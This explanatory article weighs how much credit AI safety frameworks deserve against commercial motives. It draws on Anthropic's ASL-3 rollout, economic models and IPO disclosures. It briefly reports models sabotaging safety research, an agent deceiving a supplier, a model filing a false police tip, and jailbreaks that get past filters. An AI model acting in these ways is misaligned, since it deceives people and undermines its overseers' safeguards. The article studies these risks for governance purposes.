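# Commercial and Reputational Reasons for AI Safeguards, and How Much Credit Safety Frameworks Deserve

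## Safety frameworks, safeguards and the question of what would exist anyway

Companies that develop large general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, use many safeguards, which are measures to make misuse, theft or misbehaviour of the models less likely or less harmful, whatever the motive for them. They train models to refuse some requests, limit which employees can copy a model, and sometimes release a model late or only to selected customers. Since September 2023 a growing number of developers have also published safety frameworks, which are policies in which a developer says what safeguards it will have in place if a model has certain dangerous capabilities. Most frameworks cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyberattacks and highly autonomous behaviour by models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026),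 an expert review.

How much credit safety frameworks deserve depends on which safeguards would have existed without them. Frameworks and safeguards tend to appear at the same companies, but many safeguards also help a company please customers, meet app store rules, protect trade secrets or avoid embarrassment. The company might have adopted those safeguards even if it had no framework.

### Weights, filters and tests

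A trained AI model consists largely of its weights, numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. A thief who copies the weights can run the model beyond the reach of the developer's monitoring and retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests. In the first version of its framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic (2023) judged that such retraining would almost certainly cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Filters on a product are therefore of little use once someone else has the weights, and most frameworks treat theft as a separate danger.

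Misuse filters block harmful requests and outputs. A developer can train the model to refuse, or run a classifier, a separate model that checks prompts and answers, and blocks those that look harmful. A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets past these filters, for instance by presenting a forbidden question as part of a story. Developers look for jailbreaks through red-teaming, in which experts attack a system as a malicious user would.

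Dangerous-capability tests measure what a model could do for an attacker if it had no safeguards. Testers may ask the model questions about laboratory work and compare its answers with those of biologists. They may also test whether novices with access to the model get further than novices without it. Refusals can spoil such a test, because a model that declines to answer may still be capable of answering. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, gives Anthropic's tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet as an example. Anthropic ran trials with novices, checked how far the model could automate acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on a public set of biology questions.

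### An if-then commitment from the first framework

Anthropic published its policy, the first of its kind, on 19 September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, named loosely after the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials, and placed Anthropic's model at the time, Claude 2, at level 2. The most important part of the policy was a set of conditional promises about level 3, or ASL-3.

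The condition concerns capability. A model reaches ASL-3 if access to it would substantially raise the risk of a deliberately caused catastrophe, compared with what search engines and textbooks already make possible. Anthropic had in mind events on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model also counts if it reaches this point only after further training or added tools that cost less than 1% of the original training. (Early signs that a model can replicate itself without human help trigger the same level.)

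If a model meets the condition, Anthropic cannot continue training until it has secured the weights well enough that criminals and other non-state attackers are unlikely to steal them and states could do so only at significant expense. Before anyone uses the model, Anthropic must also add automated misuse detection and let world-class experts attack the system, probably for dozens of hours on each topic. It can release the model only if the experts fail to extract information that would significantly help someone cause a catastrophe.

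Anthropic promised to test its models for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and also every three months. Effective compute is roughly the computing power that training would have needed without improvements in technique. The company designed the tests to trigger early, with a margin equal to a sixfold increase in effective compute, so that a model could not become dangerous between two tests. It activated ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, under a later version of the policy.

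### How the practice spread

The idea came from outside the companies. Anthropic credited it to the researcher Paul Christiano and to ARC Evals, which later became METR. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, as Anthropic (2026) recounted when it published the third version of its policy.

Governments then encouraged the practice. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies from the United States, China, the Middle East and Europe signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Signers that had no framework agreed to publish one before the next summit, in France, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Four more companies joined later. In December 2025 METR counted twelve developers with published frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon,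 xAI and NVIDIA. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), more than half of the frameworks dated from that year.

All twelve frameworks describe safeguards for models in use, and all but Naver's cover weight security. Only nine set capability thresholds, and only eight give conditions under which the developer would halt development. Outsiders have less to check a later decision against when a framework has no threshold, as with those of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA. Thresholds also vary in what they measure. xAI set a target that a model should answer fewer than one in twenty restricted questions about biology and chemistry. This measures how well the filter works, so a developer can meet the target however much the underlying model knows.

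### What would the developer have done without the framework?

Suppose a framework requires a safeguard and the safeguard exists. The counterfactual is what the developer would have done if it had adopted no framework. The framework effect is the difference between that and what the developer did.

Suppose a café puts a sign in its window promising to throw away any milk that has stood out for two hours, and the staff keep the promise. Without the sign, they would still have thrown out old milk, because customers who fall ill do not come back, but perhaps only after four hours. In that case, the sign makes them discard milk two hours sooner. It deserves credit for that difference, but not for the whole habit of discarding old milk. A safety framework can likewise make a safeguard stricter or bring it in earlier, or it can have no effect.

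Nobody can observe what the café would have done without its sign, or what an AI company would have done without its safety framework. An unusually careful owner might explain both the sign and the fresh milk (a confounder), and the sign might work by making the owner fear embarrassment (a mediator). An observer can compare a developer's conduct under its framework with its conduct before it had one, with the conduct of developers that have none, or with what customers would have demanded anyway.

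The first of these comparisons can be made within Anthropic's 2023 policy, because much of it described existing practice. For models of that time, the policy required an acceptable use policy, training to refuse harmful requests, and a classifier on prompts and answers. Anthropic already had all of these and said the commitments would not change its current products. It also promised to treat model weights as "core intellectual property", in keeping with pledges that it and other companies had made to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies made similar pledges on 12 September, a week before Anthropic's policy appeared. They agreed to invest in protecting unreleased weights, which *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described as the most essential part of an AI system. The larger additions in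 Anthropic's policy were its rules for stronger models that did not yet exist.

However, a pledge is weak evidence of practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites research showing that AI companies kept their earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. Their record was best on watermarks and other ways of identifying where content comes from, and worst on securing model weights. A company's earlier promise to guard its weights therefore does not establish that it guarded them well, or that it would have continued to do so.

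### Six practices and the motives that could explain them

A commercial motive is an expected effect on sales, costs, market access, liability or the value of trade secrets. A reputational motive is an expected effect on how customers, staff, investors, officials or the public regard the developer. Developers sometimes mention such motives. In the post that launched its policy, Anthropic (2023) offered "a business perspective", comparing the policy to the tests that car and aircraft makers run before selling a product, which ultimately benefit customers.

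In other frameworks, safeguards justified on safety grounds also serve a clear commercial interest. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, wrote in its framework that it would have to guard its weights and other "resource-intensive outputs" of training. xAI promised measures against large-scale distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, citing the unauthorised proliferation of advanced AI. These measures also stop competitors from copying an expensive product cheaply. Amazon's framework lists encryption, access controls and isolated networks as part of its existing security approach, and a large cloud provider has business reasons to maintain those anyway.

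The table lists six practices that safety frameworks commonly cover or that people commonly credit to them, along with a motive that could explain each practice if no framework existed.

| Practice | What the developer does | Commercial or reputational motive that could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| General misuse filters | Trains models to refuse harmful requests and blocks abusive, illegal or offensive output | Business customers and app stores may reject a product that embarrasses them; scandals damage the brand |
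| Biological-weapons classifiers | Runs separate models that detect and block help with biological weapons | An attack traced to the product could bring lawsuits, hostile regulation and lasting disgrace |
| Weight security | Restricts, encrypts and monitors access to the weights | The weights are costly to produce, and a thief or competitor who has them has the product |
| Withheld or limited releases | Delays a model, or offers it only to vetted users | The developer may lack computing power to serve everyone, want to hinder distillation, or gain publicity from a model "too powerful" to release |
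| Dangerous-capability tests | Measures what a model could do for an attacker | Early warning prevents an expensive surprise after launch, and results help to persuade officials and large customers |
| Published risk reports | Explains a model's dangers and the safeguards against them | Openness can reassure investors and buyers, attract staff and forestall stricter rules |

Published risk reports are the newest of the six in their present form. Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has required one every three to six months, and each must cover how a model's capabilities, the likely threats and the safeguards fit together. The company traces the idea to a safeguards report it produced in May 2025. The April 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has a separate chapter on these reports, with a section on external review.

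A motive that could explain a practice may not be the reason for it, and its strength can vary within a single row. For example, a company that sells access to a model wants to keep thieves out, but it may not want to pay for defences against a foreign intelligence service. The motive's strength also depends largely on who would be harmed. A chatbot that insults users harms the developer's own customers, who can complain or leave, but most victims of a biological attack would be neither the developer nor its customers. Economists would expect a company to spend too little on preventing such third-party harm unless lawsuits, regulation or public anger make it bear the cost, and how far they do so is disputed.

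### Legal duties and the Joint Commitment

Some governments now require what developers used to do voluntarily. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires the most advanced developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, according to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025). The largest must also comply with what they publish, although they may redact trade secrets (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*. In the European Union, developers can use the *Code of Practice*, final since 10 July 2025, to show compliance with the AI Act. Signatories commit to defining measurable risk tiers and protecting their models against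 theft.

The US federal government has kept to voluntary measures. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a four-point plan called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* described it as a continuation of self-regulation. The companies promised internal controls on their models' capabilities and behaviour in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to 'self-police' AI development* reported that an internal team is to check that the controls work. An independent external auditor is also to assess them, and a committee of each company's board is to review both sets of findings. Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to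 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) noted that the companies had already promised some of these steps or were taking them in some form. The accord therefore raises the same question about credit as the frameworks do.

A developer that added a safeguard in 2026 may also have done so because the law required it, so evidence about purely voluntary frameworks comes mostly from 2023 to 2025. Even in those years, developers were not acting entirely on their own. The White House had collected its first pledges before any framework existed, and several companies published their frameworks after promising governments in Seoul that they would.

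## The view that markets would have produced most safeguards

A business that builds a product on another company's AI model suffers much of the damage when the model goes wrong, because customers complain to the business and its name appears in the news. It will pay more for a model that goes wrong less often, which gives developers a reason to make their models safer whether or not they have promised to. On the market view, most safeguards arose this way, and developers mostly used safety frameworks to write down what they would have done anyway.

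The view could be true even if developers' staff care a great deal about safety, because a company may still pay mainly for the safeguards that customers want.

### Why a business would pay for a safer model

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives the example of travel agencies that use a chatbot to serve customers. If a traveller asks about cancelling a booking and the chatbot gives unqualified legal advice, the agency's reputation suffers. To prevent this, the agency can train the chatbot further on its own data, or it can pay the developer for a model that already avoids such mistakes.

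Tsoy assumes that developers maximise profit, as companies do in most economic models. Laufer and colleagues made a similar assumption in an earlier model with one developer and one customer. Some critics of AI companies think the assumption also fits real developers, including those founded to make AI safe. Training the best models is very expensive, so developers depend on investors and computing suppliers, who can insist on a return.

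Anthropic's finances show how much a developer can depend on its customers. In October 2026 the company published a prospectus for its first sale of shares to the public. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reported that nearly 2,000 customers were each paying it at least $1 million a year. The five largest supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Many customers pay according to use and have made no commitment beyond a year or so, so they can leave quickly. Anthropic cannot cut its costs as quickly, because it had agreed to buy about $637 billion of computing, with minimum payments regardless of use. A series of accidents at large customers would hurt such a company badly even if no law or policy obliged it to prevent them.

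### Insurers, auditors, buyers and investors

Customers' complaints are only one way in which an accident can cost a developer money. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, describe four others:

- **Insurance.** An insurer can charge a careless company more, exclude some kinds of damage or refuse to cover it. Tomei and colleagues compare this with commercial property in areas prone to natural disasters, where rising premiums led owners to install new roofs and make other improvements.
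- **Auditing.** An independent examiner checks a company's practices against a standard. If the result is public, a company that fails can lose the trust of customers and investors.
- **Procurement.** A large buyer can set safety requirements that a supplier must meet before it wins a contract.
- **Due diligence.** Investors look for hidden dangers before they put money into a company, and may pay less for its shares if they find some.

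Tomei and colleagues use a formula to show why uncertainty about AI lowers its value to a business. They subtract a penalty for risk from the expected return on an AI project. The penalty is the standard deviation of the return, which measures how widely it could vary, multiplied by a number that represents how strongly the business dislikes risk.

Suppose a bank values a project at its expected return minus its standard deviation times the bank's risk aversion, which is 1. A project expected to earn $10 million, with a standard deviation of $4 million, is then worth $6 million. A more reliable model with the same expected return but a standard deviation of $1 million would raise that to $9 million, so the bank would pay up to $3 million extra for it. However, Tomei and colleagues note that businesses worry less about risk when a technology is fashionable. If the bank's risk aversion fell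 to 0.2, it would pay at most $600,000 extra.

Developers sometimes take on their customers' risks. According to Tomei and colleagues, AI suppliers have offered unlimited indemnities (promises to cover a customer's losses without a cap) to keep up sales. A developer that has made such a promise saves money directly when it prevents an accident.

None of this requires a safety framework, although a framework could help an auditor or investor decide what to check. Tomei and colleagues want market pressure to work alongside regulation, supported by standard disclosures about how companies develop and use AI. They do not claim that markets alone are enough to protect society.

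### How much safety the market would pay for

Tsoy turns the reasoning about customers into a game between one developer and several competing businesses that use its model. The players move in this order:

1. The developer decides how much safety training to give the model.
2. Each business bargains separately with the developer over the fee for using the model.
3. Each business decides how much safety training to add to its own version.
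4. The businesses compete with one another by choosing how much to produce.

At each step, everyone tries to maximise profit, knowing what has already happened and anticipating what will follow. In the main version of the game, only the businesses suffer losses from accidents, through damaged reputation or fines. The developer still has a reason to invest in safety, because it can charge a higher fee for a model that saves the businesses money by causing fewer accidents.

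Safety training here means collecting data on how the model should behave and training it on them. Accidents become rarer as the data grow, but each addition helps less than the one before. Tsoy takes this pattern from research on scaling laws, which describe how AI models improve as developers train them on more data. A business's cost of producing one unit of its product is

a + b/s^β

where s is the total amount of safety data behind its version of the model. The cost would be a if safety training had made the model as good as it could be, and b/s^β is the extra cost because it has not.

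The total s includes both the developer's data and the business's own. The developer's data help every business at once, but they add less to s than the same amount of a business's own data because they suit that business less well.

A business keeps adding data until the next unit would cost as much as it saves. The next unit saves about βbA/s^(1+β), which shrinks as s grows, and costs λ. Setting the two equal and solving for s gives the market level of safety:

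k_m = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

The symbols have these meanings:

- **k_m** is the total amount of safety data that a business wants behind its version of the model when no rule requires more.
- **β** measures how quickly accidents become rarer as safety data grow. If β is 1, doubling the data halves the extra cost.
- **b** measures how much a lack of safety data costs the business for each unit it produces.
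- **A** measures how strongly the business's profit falls when its costs rise. It is larger in larger markets.
- **λ** is what the business pays to collect one more unit of data and train on it.

For example, if β is 1 and bA/λ is 10,000, the market level is the square root of 10,000, or 100. With 50 units of data, one more unit would save the business four times what it costs, so the business keeps adding data. At 100 units the saving equals the cost, and at 200 it is a quarter of the cost. If the developer's training already counts for 10 units, the business adds 90.

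The market level can change considerably. If fines or lawsuits made each accident four times as expensive for the business, b would quadruple and the market level would double to 200. The level would also double if cheaper safety training cut λ to a quarter of its current value. Customers in 2026 might therefore demand a safeguard that only a framework could have brought about in 2023.

Tsoy found that competition generally leads businesses to invest more in safety than would maximise their industry's total profit, as each tries to reduce its costs and take sales from the others. But stronger competition can reduce that investment, because it leaves every business with less profit to protect.

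### When a required minimum adds nothing

Suppose a regulator now requires every business to use a minimum amount of safety data for its version of the model. A minimum of 80 units changes nothing, because the businesses already want 100. If the minimum is 150, they have to add 50 more. The rule deserves credit only for those 50 units, because the market would have supplied the other 100 without it.

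A regulator could instead apply the floor to the developer. Tsoy found that the businesses would respond by cutting their own safety training until they did none. The table shows both kinds of rule, using the same numbers as before and weighting the developer's data by how much they help each business.

| Rule | Developer's contribution | Business's contribution | Total | Added by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
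| None | 10 | 90 | 100 | – |
| Each business's version must reach 80 | 10 | 90 | 100 | 0 |
| Each business's version must reach 150 | 10 | 140 | 150 | 50 |
| Developer must contribute 60 | 60 | 40 | 100 | 0 |
| Developer must contribute 150 | 150 | 0 | 150 | 50 |

Safety frameworks resemble a minimum safety standard that applies only to the developer, since they set out what the developer will do but not what its customers will. If the comparison holds, a developer could do six times as much safety work to keep a promise and leave the final products no safer, because its customers would do correspondingly less.

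But customers can cut only the work they are already doing. A travel agency has little reason to train its chatbot not to help with biological weapons, because a biological attack would rarely cost the agency anything. For such harms, b is close to zero, and so is the market level that customers would pay for. Almost anything a developer promised and delivered would then be an addition, unless the developer had its own reasons to provide it.

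Tsoy's results concern rules that a regulator enforces perfectly, with audits and fines large enough to ensure compliance. Applying the results to a voluntary policy is an inference, because a developer can break or rewrite such a policy. A promise to reach 80 costs the developer nothing extra, but a promise to reach 150 costs it money for as long as the promise lasts, so the developer has the most reason to abandon the promises that could add the most. A developer whose promises all lie below the market level would have a perfect record of keeping them, so a good record does not show that the promises added safeguards.

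Under other assumptions, such as those in the model by Laufer and colleagues, weak safety regulation can reduce investment in safety. Tsoy attributes this result to the model's simpler treatment of safety costs and to the absence of competition and bargaining among several customers.

### Where even ordinary safety can fall short

The market view is also weaker for developers than for their customers. A developer pays the whole cost of its safety training but receives only part of the benefit, because its business customers keep some of it when they bargain over fees. Tsoy found that the developer may therefore invest less in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit.

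The gap can be large. Suppose the developer and each business have equal bargaining power, and businesses pay a subscription. Suppose also that the developer must collect four times as much safety data to make the data twice as useful to each business. As long as the businesses add their own data, the developer will collect only a quarter of the amount that would be best for the industry. The businesses make up the difference, so their products are no less safe, but many pay separately for work the developer could have done once. They would gain if they all paid the developer to do more, but each bargains alone, and the developer cannot charge any of them for the full benefit.

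Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risks and considers lower-impact errors, such as offensive output, unqualified advice and help with misconduct. These errors happen often enough for a business to notice them and learn whether more training reduces them. The model therefore supports the market view most strongly for general misuse filters. It gives much less reason to think customers would have paid for classifiers against biological weapons or defences against foreign spies.

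### Reputation and customers who come back

A developer may also protect its own reputation, which Tsoy's main model doesn't include. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, explained how reputation can keep a seller honest even when no court enforces its promises. Buyers pay somewhat more than a good product costs to make, and the seller keeps earning this premium as long as they return. If the seller secretly lowers the quality, it saves money once but loses the premium when buyers find out and leave.

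Suppose a seller could save $1 million by lowering quality, but would lose a premium of $200,000 a year if buyers found out. At an interest rate of 10%, the future premiums are worth $2 million today, so the seller does better by keeping quality high. But if buyers never found out, it could save the $1 million and keep the premiums too. Reputation therefore works well when buyers return often and can judge what they bought.

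Business customers of AI developers meet both conditions for many safeguards. They use the models every day, and those that pay by usage can switch to another developer. They notice when a chatbot insults someone or when a coding agent, a model that carries out programming tasks on its own, deletes the wrong files. But a company that uses a model for programming cannot tell from that use whether the model would help someone else grow a dangerous virus, or how well the developer protects the model's weights. For safeguards like these, customers must rely on tests, audits, news reports or the developer's word.

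The harm may also fall on someone who is not a customer. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, studied publicly traded companies that had violated environmental rules, comparing each company's loss in market value with its fines, damages and clean-up costs. The losses were about the same size as these legal penalties, so the law appeared to punish the companies much more than damage to their reputations did. A much larger loss would have suggested that investors expected customers and business partners to turn away.

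A biological attack carried out with the help of an AI model would probably resemble factory pollution, which can harm people who never buy from the factory while its customers get exactly what they paid for. If reputation works the same way for AI as for pollution, developers will mostly prevent harm to outsiders when courts or regulators make that harm expensive. The comparison is imperfect, because an attack that killed thousands of people would attract far more attention than most environmental violations, and staff, investors and officials might abandon the developer even if its customers did not.

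### Who pays when an outsider suffers

Third-party harm is the main objection to the market view, because the term b in the formula for the market level includes only the costs that reach the business using the model. Suppose these are a tenth of the total harm, and outsiders bear the rest. If the business had to pay for all of it, bA/λ would be 100,000 instead of 10,000, and the business would want about 316 units of safety data instead of 100. (This calculation extends Tsoy's formula beyond the harms it was designed for.) A promise of 150 units would then exceed what customers demand but still be less than half of what the total harm would justify.

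Tomei and colleagues describe AI risk as a market failure because businesses have trouble measuring the risks to themselves, and prices leave out the harm to others. The expected return in their own formula, for instance, includes only the investing business's gains and losses unless someone deliberately adds the effects on others. Competition makes the problem worse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warned that the pace of development can push developers to put speed ahead of managing risk.

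Very large disasters are another problem for this view, because shareholders cannot lose more than their shares are worth. Anthropic's 2023 policy was meant for events that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while the company had about $130 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026, according to Fried. Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*. If nobody can insure against an event, developers cannot get lower premiums by making it less likely.

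Even so, a valuable company has a lot to lose. Anthropic's last funding round before the share sale valued it at $965 billion, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*. Shareholders would lose all of that in a disaster that destroyed the company, so they have a strong interest in preventing one. They have less reason to care whether a disaster costs the public one trillion dollars or ten, since they would lose everything either way.

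Defenders of the market view can also reply that customers want agents that stay on task. A model that pursues its own aims is a poor product, and the training that keeps it obedient to a customer may also prevent much worse behaviour. Developers are at risk too, because they use their own models. Anthropic said in its prospectus that its models write a large and growing share of its code and do more and more of its research, including safety research. Nolan reported the company's warning that misbehaving models could undermine this work or introduce weaknesses into future models. A company in that position would want reliable models even if it had no customers.

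The reply is persuasive for misbehaviour that gets in the customer's way. It is weaker when an agent serves the customer at someone else's expense, for example by deceiving a supplier to get a better price. It does not apply to misuse, because a terrorist who asks for help with a weapon wants the model to stay on task too. Mistakes that barely affect the customer can also harm outsiders. In 2026 Philadelphia police officials said an Anthropic model had submitted a false tip in a homicide investigation, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). A false tip can waste detectives' time and put an innocent person under suspicion, even if none of them are the model's customers.

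### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic's prospectus shows which of these risks a leading developer expects to affect its own finances. *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) reports that the discussion of risks takes up about 30% of the document. The risks include catastrophes, lost jobs and rogue agents. Chakravorti, the dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, argued that Anthropic counts these harms only to the extent that they could cost the company money. For example, the prospectus mentions excessive reliance on AI once and does not mention that workers may lose their skills. He proposed that the company publish a second document about the harms to everyone else.

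Some of the risks in the prospectus give Anthropic a clear financial reason to invest in safety. ABC News reported that the company conceded its safeguards "are incomplete" and that people had already got around them. The company also warned that its most capable models could give meaningful help to people trying to make biological or chemical weapons. Such failures could damage its brand and its business. Before the prospectus appeared, an analyst interviewed by Morningstar said safety was "central to" Anthropic's brand and advised investors to look for serious incidents and for details of testing and monitoring, the kind of due diligence Tomei and colleagues have in mind. The analyst also wanted to know whether stronger safeguards could delay products or limit what Anthropic earns from its most capable models.

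The prospectus also describes a case in which a reputation for strict limits could drive some customers away. Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War then designated the company a supply-chain risk. According to Nolan, Anthropic told investors that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however the courts ruled, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

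Anthropic's views on AI policy carry a similar risk. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company warned these views could lead to "political backlash", including investigations and worse treatment in government contracts, but expected to continue its political advocacy. Chakravorti noted that Anthropic also warned that its public statements about AI risks could become evidence against it in lawsuits. A developer that considered only its legal costs might therefore prefer to publish less about the dangers of its models.

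One figure in the prospectus suggests how much revenue Anthropic might lose by enforcing its rules more strictly. Fried reported that between 5% and 7% of the company's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who broke its policies or terms of service. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion. If the share was the same in that quarter, these customers paid Anthropic between about $0.8 billion and $1.2 billion in three months. However, the figure covers more than dangerous misuse. Some outside experts believe that much of the money came from distillation, which competitors can use to copy a model. A developer that prevents this may gain more in the long run than it loses in fees.

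A prospectus is weak evidence of why a company adopted its safeguards. Companies list many risks partly to protect themselves from investor lawsuits, and they have reason to present their spending as good business. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thought Anthropic was trying to sound like a normal company and was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If he is right, the prospectus makes Anthropic look more driven by profit than it is.

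Anthropic's legal form is also a reason to doubt that it simply maximises profit. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct materially affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. The cover of its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), describes this duty. A trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic can generally choose a majority of the company's board.

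It is uncertain whether these arrangements would withstand commercial pressure. Mowshowitz concluded that the founders, together with employees, could overrule the trust. Sharma (2026), an adviser on AI standards, explained in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* that an outside shareholder or group must hold at least 10% of certain voting shares for a year to enforce the trust agreement. Sharma also asked what would happen if the safety team wanted more tests while the sales team wanted to release a model on time. Anthropic told investors that its assessments may lead it to delay a model, restrict access to it or withhold it from general use. Under its framework, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether the risk assessment and the resulting plans are adequate. Sharma suggested that before approving a launch, a board should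 work out what a 90-day delay would cost and make sure the company could afford it.

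## The view that frameworks produced safeguards that markets would not

Customers have little reason to pay for defences against biological weapons, so a safety framework could make a large difference there. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's safety policy, wrote in February 2026 that Anthropic had made its models more resistant to jailbreaks for chemical and biological weapons than it would have without something very much like the policy. This is the most direct claim on record about what a developer would have done without its framework.

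The claim is narrow. It covers a few kinds of dangerous request, and Karnofsky considered the policy's effect on security more mixed.

### Why one team cannot build a robust filter

Anthropic protects its more capable models with Constitutional Classifiers, misuse filters that follow a written set of rules. According to Karnofsky, researchers gave this work priority largely because the policy put pressure on them to stop jailbreaks. But a classifier that works in the laboratory protects nobody until it runs on every product, and this depends on many people who have other priorities:

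- Engineers have to build the classifiers into the systems that serve customers, and update them whenever those systems change.
- Someone has to make them cheap and fast without weakening them too much.
- Staff have to deal with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers block, and decide which customers should be exempt.
- Cloud companies that sell Anthropic's models have to run the same classifiers on their own platforms.

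A gap in any of these places can let an attacker in. If six teams each have an independent 80% chance of doing their part properly, the chance that all six succeed is about 26%. If a shared goal raises each team's chance to 97%, the chance that all six succeed rises to about 83%.

Anthropic's leadership had publicly announced such a goal in its policy, so staff in every department could see that it mattered. The Responsible Scaling Officer took part in decisions that might weaken the filters and met regularly with the departments involved. Karnofsky, who advised the officer, helped teams work out what ASL-3 required of them. He would have expected the filters to be easy to get past without the policy, because some people would have prioritised the work and others would not.

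Anthropic calls this effect a forcing function, meaning a commitment that pushes people to do work they might otherwise put off. In version 3 of its policy, Anthropic said such work can require sacrifices from several departments and conflict with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities". Ordinary business pressure would therefore tend to crowd it out.

Karnofsky thinks a forcing function works best when the goal is ambitious but achievable, as ASL-3 was. The next levels seemed to require defences against state-backed attackers, and nobody saw a realistic way to build those in time. The urgency that had driven the work on ASL-3 was gone. Karnofsky said that in a 5-kilometre race, he would run faster trying to beat his own record than trying to beat the world record.

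Anthropic's first full risk report, published in February 2026, shows some of the coordination he described. The company regularly sent identical test prompts to its own platform and those of Amazon and Google to check that the classifiers blocked the same content. It had agreed to exempt up to 10,000 users at one large life sciences company from the classifiers. In November 2025 it stopped exempting whole organisations and began to require large ones to show which employees needed an exemption. These details confirm that the classifiers depended on many departments, but they don't show that the departments would have failed without the policy.

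### What the timing and the tests suggest

In October 2024, 13 months after promising the ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic published plans for four layers of protection: controls on who could use a less restricted model, real-time classifiers, slower, more thorough monitoring, and a rapid response to new jailbreaks. It started putting the safeguards in place while its latest model was still below the threshold, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), and activated them with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

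The promise came 20 months before the safeguard, so Anthropic was not recording existing practice. But this order does not prove that the promise caused the safeguard. The people who wrote the promise were worried about biological weapons, and the same worry might have led them to build classifiers anyway once the models became more capable.

Anthropic's own products give some evidence that customer demand did not cause its safeguards. In February 2026 the company sold Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheaper model, without ASL-3 protections, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had them. If customers had been asking for biological classifiers, Anthropic would have had reason to put them on all three. Instead, it chose which models to protect according to how dangerous it thought each one was. However, a careful developer with no framework might have made a similar choice to save money on weaker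 models.

The test results for Claude Opus 4 are stronger evidence. Anthropic gave participants two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who also had Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much. Anthropic had set 2.8 times as the threshold for ASL-3, and every plan contained critical errors. Anthropic could have used either fact to argue that the model did not need stricter safeguards.

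Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards to Opus 4 before it had established that the model needed them. When it activated ASL-3, it explained that its policy requires a developer to treat a model as having reached a threshold until the developer has shown that the model is sufficiently far below it. This rule put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to release Opus 4 with lighter protection. More than nine months later, Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. If the policy had required proof of danger first, Anthropic might still not have applied the safeguards by then.

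The filters also appear stronger than ordinary refusal training. Anyone can find methods online that get most unprotected models to answer a wide range of forbidden questions. Between May 2025 and February 2026, Anthropic learned of no such public method that worked against its biological classifiers, although it offered up to $45,000 for each new one and had more than 100 people trying in an average month. Participants and outside testers found some jailbreaks privately. Most of these seemed to make the model's answers worse, but Anthropic took longer to fix them than it had hoped.

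However, the lack of public jailbreaks may partly reflect who was looking for them. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 report, Mowshowitz noted that the UK AI Security Institute seemed much better at finding new jailbreaks than the company's other testers. He doubted that even the institute was close to the limit of what skilled attackers could do.

### Anthropic's own verdict

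When Anthropic published version 3 of the policy in February 2026, it assessed how well the earlier versions had worked. It wrote that it had developed more accurate classifiers to comply with ASL-3, and counted this as a success. It also found that a single company could implement ASL-3 at a reasonable cost. The other successes it listed were the similar frameworks that other developers had adopted and the laws that now require such documents.

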